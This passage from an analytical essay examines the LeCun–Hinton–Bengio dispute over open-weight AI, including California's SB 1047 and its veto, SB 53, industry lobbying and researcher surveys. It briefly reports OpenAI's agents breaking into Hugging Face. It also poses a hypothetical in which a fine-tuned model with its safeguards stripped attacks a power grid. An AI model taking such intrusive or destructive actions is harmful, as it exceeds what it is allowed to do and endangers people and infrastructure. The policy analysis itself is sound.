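Some evidence also supports LeCun's side. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thought this overstated because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a criminal group, which can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face has far more expertise than a typical hospital, so its success is weak evidence of how less capable defenders would fare.

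All the hacking results come from tests, not from counts of real attacks. The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no staff trying to stop the intruder, which made the attacker's job easier. But AISI did not try every way of getting the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

There is much less evidence on biology. None of these government evaluations repeated the 2024 experiments by comparing volunteers who had a current open-weight model with people who had only the internet. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

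## The test case of California's SB 1047

California's legislature had to decide what to do about dangerous models in 2024, before most of these tests had taken place. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced that February, would have required the developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio supported it and LeCun opposed it. In 2023 they had mostly argued about hypothetical rules, but now anyone could check their claims against the text of a bill.

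### What the bill asked of developers

The version that both houses passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the largest of the original LLaMA models needed

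6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

or about 1/180 of the threshold. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill in June, it described the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The precautions were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Comparably grave harms also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. This exclusion resembles the idea of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed in February.

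A developer of a covered model would have had to:

1. before training, protect the model against theft and tampering, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and publish a safety protocol describing how it would test for danger;
2. before release, assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards;
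3. withhold the model from the public if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm;
4. afterwards, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The protocol, audits and reports would have been much the same work whether or not a company published its weights. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so a company could publish its weights and comply by being able to stop its own copies. A duty that covered copies on other people's computers would have been a bigger obstacle to open release, because the company could not switch those off. The bill also required developers to make it possible to trace harmful actions back to the model, which is hard once other people can alter it, but only "to the extent reasonably possible".

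The tests and the ban on unreasonable risk mattered far more. The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company planning to publish weights therefore had to consider how other people would modify the model, as well as test the version it intended to release.

### From April to August

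The bill had been much harsher in the spring. This table compares the April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the version the California Legislature passed.

| Provision | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or enough to match such a model of 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
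| Shutdown | All copies in a person's custody, control or possession | Only copies the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned copies | Always derivatives of the original, whatever the fine-tuner spent | The fine-tuner becomes the developer at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Compliance papers | Certified under penalty of perjury | No special criminal penalty |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency and a new nine-member board |

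Under the April text, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after outsiders had modified the model. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. This was not quite right, because the exemption was optional. But a developer without the exemption had to be able to shut the model down, and the April definition of a shutdown covered copies in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. On a broad reading, that meant copies held by anyone, so nobody could have lawfully published the weights of a model without the exemption.

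According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the senator said he meant the shutdown requirement to cover only copies in the developer's possession, and promised amendments to make this clear. In June legislators added the cost threshold and dropped the exemption, and the Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The draft definition of a shutdown still listed "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it, but the final version added that condition.

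The last large changes to the bill came in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amended bill required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, which means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The state could now collect civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction earlier. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill.

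### A stranger fine-tunes the model

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and posts the weights. A stranger then spends $10,000 fine-tuning a copy until it no longer refuses anything, and uses it to attack an electricity grid, causing $600 million in damage.

The stranger has committed a crime but has no duties under SB 1047 because they spent far less than $10 million. The damage exceeds $500 million and the model carried out the attack, so the harm is a "critical harm" under the bill. The company has to stop the copies it controls, but the stranger's copy keeps running.

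It is harder to say whether the company is liable. The legislature's definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the stranger's copy, and MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also described the August amendment as an exemption for cheaper fine-tuned models. That exemption probably would not protect the company, because the company also had to take reasonable care that the original model did not "materially enable" a critical harm, and the stranger started from the original.

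The case would then depend on what the company did before release. If it had paid experts to fine-tune private copies for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later, and they had found that the model added little to existing tools, the company would have a good defence. Its defence would be weak if it had tested only the version with safeguards, knowing that people routinely remove them. A court would consider four factors, none of them decisive alone: the quality of the safety protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risk.

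If the company lost the case, it could face a civil penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost ($15 million) for a first violation and up to 30% ($45 million) for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. If the losses were $600 million, the company would worry much more about damages than about the penalty.

If the same company had kept its weights private, the stranger would have had to get past its safeguards and monitoring. Suppose the model carried a 4% risk of critical harm without safeguards, and the safeguards on a closed service cut that to 0.4%. If a court considered anything above 1% unreasonable, the company could sell access to the model but not publish its weights. The bill set no numerical limit on risk, but it would have had the same kind of effect on any model that was dangerous without safeguards and tolerable with them. For a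 model that was harmless either way, publishing the weights would have made almost no difference.

### Killing open source, or the bare minimum

In a post on X on 12 July, while the bill still required "reasonable assurance", LeCun praised an argument by Andrew Ng. He wrote that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI" and would "significantly slow down or stop AI innovation". Fortune (2024) reproduced the post.

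On 7 August, Hinton and Bengio answered the bill's critics, without naming LeCun, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. They wrote it with Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The four pointed out that the bill did not require a licence or government permission to train or release a model, and did not hold companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. They wrote that AI systems that could cause catastrophes faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers".

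They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may still object to paying for audits, or fear that a jury will blame it for an attack it did little to enable.

The letter did not discuss open models, but Lessig did in an interview. He had founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work freely, and had sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation, so his concern was hard to attribute to a dislike of openness. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* quotes him: "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free." But he thought existing models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and said that open models might be the only way for developing countries to get access to AI.

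Bengio discussed open release in a *Fortune* opinion piece on 15 August, which Wiener's office had helped arrange. He was replying to Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Bengio (2024) gave the example of an open model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use, and wrote that "we can never go back". He welcomed the limit on the shutdown duty, which he said was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. But he admitted that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

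Hinton's own statement put less emphasis on how mild the bill was. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton calling the bill "a very sensible approach" and saying it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth".

The final text of the bill contradicts LeCun's claim. People could have kept publishing, copying and fine-tuning every model below the threshold, which by the committee's account meant every model known in June 2024. A company could still have published the weights of a model above the threshold if it had taken reasonable care and the remaining risk was not unreasonable. LeCun's post is easier to defend as a forecast about the most capable models. The bill would have stopped developers from releasing the weights of models that were too dangerous without their safeguards. A cautious company might have withheld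 much less dangerous models too, because nobody knew in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, and a company that gives a model away has little revenue to offset the legal risk.

The professors described the bill more accurately. It required no licence, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law merely because a catastrophe happened. Their statement that the bill relied on companies' own assessments was true but incomplete, because the final version also required annual independent audits. Bengio approved of both approaches in one article, praising the bill for relying on self-assessment but also writing that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework".

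"Light touch" fairly describes the duties a large company would have had while nothing went wrong, but it less fairly describes how the bill would have affected the open release of frontier models. Bengio's remark about box-checking suggests that he knew this. He wanted the law to make companies think hard before publishing very capable models. LeCun saw that as the end of open source, at least for the models he thought would matter most.

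### Where the companies stood

Most of the leading AI companies opposed SB 1047, which was a chance to get rules that would burden open models if they wanted such rules.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported the bill's focus on safety, but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It thought state rules would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It also wrote that balancing open and closed models involved trade-offs "best managed by federal authorities". SB 1047 was milder than the federal licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate fifteen months earlier.

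Google and Meta also sent Wiener their concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta's were partly about openness. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that in June Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said that no benchmarks yet existed for the safety tests in the bill. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". Sherman's point about benchmarks was fair, because without agreed tests neither Meta nor a court could be sure what reasonable care required.

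Anthropic came close to supporting the bill. It had asked for amendments in July and got many of them, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It expected serious potential for misuse in perhaps one to three years. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors might distract from safety. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, supported the bill.

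| Organisation | Position in summer 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules |
| Google | Expressed concerns |
| Meta | Expressed concerns, especially about open release |
| Anthropic | Mild support after amendments |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Expressed concerns |

Most of the companies said to benefit from AI regulation lobbied against SB 1047, while people sincerely worried about AI's risks supported it. This counts against the theory that incumbents as a group were using fear to get rules passed. It fits especially badly with LeCun's account of Hinton and Bengio as inadvertent helpers, because two of the three companies whose leaders he had accused opposed the bill.

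Anthropic is the best evidence for the theory, because it was a closed developer and told Newsom that the burden would be feasible "for companies like ours". But it asked the state to impose only the burdens necessary to prevent catastrophes, and it did not mention open models in its letter. Many of the amendments it obtained eased the bill's requirements for all developers, including Meta.

A defender of the theory could argue that OpenAI may have preferred federal rules because it expected more influence over them. OpenAI's letter provides little evidence either way, because the federal bills it endorsed there were meant to support a safety institute, widen access to research computing and teach people about AI. As the letter described them, none of these bills would have restricted open weights.

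### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who thought there was no problem to solve. He was willing to consider a law for California alone if Congress did nothing.

His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. Smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in risky settings or for important decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules informed by evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

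The first objection was sound. From 2027, the state agency could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but only the legislature could have removed the $100 million floor. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $150 million one year would cost $75 million the next and fall outside the law, however dangerous it was. The second objection was less fair, because the bill's tests and safeguards all concerned critical harms, and the developer of a model that only summarised emails could easily have shown that it posed no such risk.

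Newsom did not mention open models, so his veto was not an endorsement of LeCun's argument. His two objections also have different implications for open models. Covering smaller models would affect many more people who publish weights, while regulating risky uses would be closer to the product regulation that LeCun had accepted in 2023. But a law about uses would do little about the stranger in the example, who does not register the use with anyone.

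Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. These main provisions came from recommendations by experts Newsom had convened. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and allows 15 days for an incident report, compared with 72 hours in the vetoed SB 1047.

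SB 53 applies to both open-weight and closed developers, and a company can meet these duties without controlling the copies that people have downloaded. Legislators left out the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model in California must therefore explain how it manages the risk, but the law forbids the release only if the company's own protocol does.

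## Whether the quarrel polarized the wider debate

In December, Fortune (2024) reported that the fight over SB 1047 had left Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, concerned about fragmentation within the AI community. A year earlier, Song had written a paper on AI risks with Hinton and Bengio, while other researchers were signing statements in defence of openness.

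A debate can polarize in three ways. Opinions can move further apart, people can sort themselves into two camps, and each camp can stop believing in the other's good faith. Each of these can happen without the others. If the people in the middle go quiet, for example, a field will look split although nobody has changed their mind.

### Whether opinions moved apart

The three laureates' views did diverge. According to VentureBeat, only a year before the quarrel LeCun and Hinton had both defended deep learning against Marcus and other critics who said it had "hit a wall". LeCun's views then stayed roughly the same, while Hinton and Bengio changed theirs. In an autumn 2023 interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio said he had paid little attention to the danger for years, although one of his students,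 David Krueger, was very concerned about it. Like many of his colleagues, he had thought it was too far away to do anything about.

There is little sign that the rest of the field moved in the same way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 22.1 to 23 points. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so chance could easily explain both changes. The mean was far above the median in both years because some researchers gave very high answers. The second survey ran in autumn 2023, however, so it is better evidence of the effect of that spring's open letters than of the quarrel's.

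Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two groups of experts. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. But Field surveyed the experts at only one point in time, so the results can't show whether the division was growing.

### Three texts from the autumn of 2023

The texts that people signed around the time of the British summit provide better evidence of sorting. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) had 24 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. It also called for regulators to register models, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and test advanced systems for dangerous abilities before deployment. Developers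 would be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For "exceptionally capable future AI systems", the paper recommended that governments be prepared to license development, halt it, control access, and require security good enough to stop hackers working for a state.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* did not mention open-source AI, but one of its proposed measures would have required companies to protect model weights from foreign governments. A company cannot do that and also post the weights online, so the measure would have ruled out open release for the systems it covered. These were only future systems that might, for instance, escape human control. The paper also asked regulators not to burden academic research or "small and predictable AI models". In May 2024, the journal *Science* published a later version as *Managing extreme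 AI risks amid rapid progress*, a title that put more stress on catastrophe.

LeCun and Ng signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which came out in the week of the summit and collected 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but said that closed ones do too. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They asked for more independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new developers. The statement does not discuss extinction or object to any particular law, and its signatories acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released".

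These signatories included Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, but also Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two were researchers at Bengio's own institute, Mila. None of the 82 people Mozilla lists first co-wrote the risk paper. Prominent people did seem to be choosing sides, although the two texts barely contradict each other. Someone could favor openness for nearly all systems and still want strict access controls for a future one that might escape human control, and Bengio's own view was close to this.

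LeCun also signed a letter from Andreessen Horowitz to President Biden, whose executive order of 30 October set out plans for testing AI models and required some developers to report to the government. The signatories included the heads of Mistral, Replit and Shopify, according to The Washington Post's *Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical* (2023), which the Press Herald reprinted. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Post that reporting requirements would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

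The letter falsely claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of not being able to see the logic behind a model's answers. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes Neel Nanda, who leads research on this problem at Google DeepMind, as saying that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, later explained that he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue." The website belongs to campaigners against superintelligence, who have an interest in embarrassing their opponents, but Carmack's explanation is in his own words. He seems to have signed more to show which side he was on than to endorse every sentence. LeCun's signature is harder to excuse, because he knew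 the subject as well as anyone.

### Godfathers, optimists and pessimists

The press made the division look neater than it was. VentureBeat counted Ng as a fourth "godfather" and put two men on each side of the argument over existential risk. The Peak assigned Hinton to "Team AI Might Kill Us All".

Five weeks later, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance. Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, described an industry that had "fractured into camps around the idea of openness". This division was different from the scientists' quarrel and was mostly between companies with different business models. But LeCun was prominent in both, and The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) included his complaint about other scientists' doomsday talk in a story about corporate lobbying.

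The "godfather" label also gave people outside the field an authority to cite. A writer for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, criticised Biden's order by urging readers to heed "a warning from AI godfather Yann LeCun" about companies that wanted the field to themselves. Readers of such pieces might not learn that Hinton and Bengio, who share the label, disagreed with him.

Neither LeCun nor Bengio fit well the labels commentators often gave them, optimist for LeCun and pessimist for Bengio. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards, while LeCun was gloomy about what a few companies would do if they controlled everyone's information. Another shorthand was p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives LeCun 0% and Hinton about 50%, figures taken from a list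 kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Even an accurate figure would not show whether a person wanted companies to release weights.

### Two questions treated as one

LeCun's call to the silent majority in October 2023 combined disbelief in AI extinction scenarios with support for open source in one sentence. He feared that talk of extinction would lead governments to ban open models, and Bengio thought that the greater the danger, the stronger the reason to restrict them. The two issues are therefore connected, but a person's view on extinction does not determine their view on open source.

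In a March 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2024), LeCun wrote that some people who wanted to limit open-source AI invoked "military and economic security", while others invoked "the fantasy of existential risk". He was joining an argument between investors. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI who was worried mainly about China, had compared open-sourcing AI to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project.

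| | Favours open release | Would restrict the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Treats extinction as a serious risk** | Emad Mostaque, who signed the statement on extinction while his company published weights | Hinton and Bengio |
| **Thinks extinction unlikely, or argues on other grounds** | LeCun and Ng | Khosla |

Most of the public argument was between people who, like Hinton and Bengio, take the risk of extinction seriously and oppose open release, and people who, like LeCun and Ng, dismiss the risk and favour open release. This can hide how many researchers hold other views, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers take extinction seriously, and that 60% of both the worried and the unworried favour open release. Then 120 people agree with Hinton and Bengio on both questions and 420 agree with LeCun. The other 460, nearly half the field, are either worried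 but in favour of open release or unworried but against it. Hardly anyone defends these combinations in public, so newspaper readers might not realize that anyone holds them.

### People who fitted neither camp

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, rejected the extinction argument and accused big technology firms of exploiting it. LeCun's position was similar, but Whittaker also distrusted Meta and doubted that releasing models did much to reduce the largest companies' control of AI.

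Several advocacy groups took a similar position. In November 2023, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and 19 other organisations thanked Vice President Kamala Harris for addressing discriminatory algorithms and harmful facial recognition rather than "industry-led talking points". A month later, advocates wrote to the White House that large companies might use AI to entrench their dominance (Tech Oversight Project, 2023). LeCun shared this fear, but he had signed a letter against the executive order that the advocates welcomed.

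Commenting on the November exchange between the laureates, Marcus agreed with LeCun that deep learning systems do not really understand anything, and thought Hinton had only an intuition to the contrary. But he wrote that LeCun had no plausible argument about regulation and risk, "just a hope", and he thought Tegmark had won.

Mozilla called its own approach *A Third Way on AI* (2023), and Lovely also counted three sides. One was AI ethics researchers, who study the harm existing systems do. Many of them saw talk of extinction as a distraction. Bengio had worked on present harms for eight years before he began to warn about extinction. He told Lovely that the choice between the two concerns was a false one, and he called the split "a sad division".

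### The silent majority

Like LeCun, Casado claimed to speak for a silent majority, though neither man offered any figures. Casado told the *Washington Post* that most AI engineers and entrepreneurs were too busy building things to lobby politicians. His majority disliked regulation, while LeCun's was made up of scientists and engineers who favoured open source and either doubted that AI would cause human extinction or trusted people to keep it safe.

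The 2023 survey partly supports LeCun. Its published median and spread imply that at least three quarters of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question about extinction put the probability at 24% or lower. But half chose 5% or more, far above the risk of the asteroid strike he had used as a comparison. He was therefore surely speaking for most of the field if not believing in extinction scenarios means thinking them unlikely, but probably not if it means thinking them too remote to worry about.

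The answers also depended on the wording. A separate group answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though this outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that received 5%. The 5% figure is best read as evidence that many researchers took the possibility seriously, rather than as a measurement of the risk.

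Lovely cited the 5% median in introducing the interview with Bengio. Bengio mentioned a different 5%, joking that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1% to perhaps that level. He then said more seriously that a majority still felt uncomfortable with the question, which is close to what LeCun claimed. Bengio said that people have to read about the risks before the risks make sense to them. Field's survey fits this explanation, since the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. But the causation could run the other way, with people reading about AI safety because they are already worried.

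The most vocal people are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a similar question at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average.

None of the 2023 survey's three questions about extinction mentioned releasing weights. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers how openly they should share various aspects of their research. On the whole, they thought the field should encourage sharing but not require it. LeCun told the Senate much the same about openness. However, the 2021 survey predates ChatGPT and was not about models that might be dangerous.

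Even if most researchers agreed with LeCun on each question, those who agreed with him on both could still be a minority. If 60% dismiss the risk of extinction and 60% favour open release, the share who do both could be anything from 20% to 60%. Finding the actual share would require a survey that asked the same people both questions.

### An old division or a new one

The quarrel may simply have exposed an existing division. Opinions on extinction risk varied as widely in 2022 as in 2023. Researchers had also argued over releasing models since 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages because it feared malicious use. The companies had commercial reasons to disagree, whatever the scientists said. Chris Padilla of IBM told Fortune (2023) that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach", and that Microsoft had opposed open-source competitors for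 decades.

This explains the spread of opinion and the lobbying well, but it is less convincing about the loss of good faith, which seems to have been the greatest harm. At a hearing in May 2023, Marcus and Senator Hawley had raised regulatory capture as a problem in designing an agency. By the following winter, people were using it to dismiss the warnings about AI risk themselves. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum, has a section called "The Threat of AI Doomerism". Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Casado's firm, told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". LeCun did not start this, but he must have made it more respectable, as a Turing Award winner who accused the leading companies by name.

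Bengio also expressed distrust of his critics. When Lovely asked about those who called the risk speculative, he replied, "I think it's dishonest." He said nobody could have statistics on an event that had never happened, and people had no choice but to speculate about it. He also said it was "not an honest argument" to claim that existential risk distracted from present harms. He was judging arguments, not anyone's income, but he still questioned the honesty of people who may simply have disagreed with him.

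Meanwhile, the three laureates agreed on a good deal:

- Machines will eventually be more intelligent than people.
- Researchers should be working on systems that people can control.
- Governments should regulate some uses of AI, though LeCun would exempt research and development.
- A few technology executives should not decide by themselves how society uses AI.

Bengio accepted part of LeCun's argument about good AI and bad AI. He told Lovely that if North Korea had a system with superhuman programming skills, other countries would need their own AI to defend themselves.

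### What remained in 2026

When the argument over Chinese open-weight models broke out in July 2026, chief executives had largely replaced the scientists in the debate. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summed up the issue as whether safety comes from "spreading powerful AI or containing it", which also describes the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton in 2023.

Others still used LeCun's comparison with open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, likened open weights to the open-source movement of the 1980s. About 25 organisations first signed Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and the longer list of signatories that Microsoft (2026) published in August included Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. Willison quoted the letter's argument that open weights let a broad community find a model's vulnerabilities and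 develop safeguards. Amodei disputed this, as well as the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), he called the opposite "at least as likely".

Suspicion of motives had also lasted. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that critics immediately accused the signatories of bad faith and of protecting established companies from competition. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng still complained of lobbying for regulatory capture. LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, and in November 2026 he made it against Amodei by name.

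In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) thought self-interest had taken over on every side of the debate. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, included his fellow academics, who depend on open models for research. He still took the safety argument seriously. He wrote that safeguards on a closed model can fail, but that there is a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. This comparison is more modest than Bengio's machine gun analogy because it does not assume that locks always work.

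Hinton's nuclear comparison fared worse. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor them and keep the option of restricting them later. In August 2025, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg) described a shift in Washington from pausing AI to winning a race, and discussed why people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk.

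China's progress also changed the grounds for restricting open models. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had considered blocking Chinese companies' AI software in 2025, well before Kimi K3. When Moonshot was accused of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which it denied, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechRadar. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, answered that the only reason to ban such models might be anti-competitive. LeCun had made the same charge, but their opponents mostly talked about theft and national security. The strongest pressure to restrict open models now came from people who argued as Khosla had in 2024, and had little to do with fears of extinction.

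People still feared losing control of AI, but they expressed that fear in a petition separate from the letter on open weights. The two appeared within a week of each other, and The Next Web saw "opposite instincts" in them. Yet OpenAI signed the letter, and Altman told reporters that its researchers had helped to shape the petition. Axios described him as trying to take both sides. Whatever his motives, someone can consistently want open models today and a way to slow more dangerous systems later.
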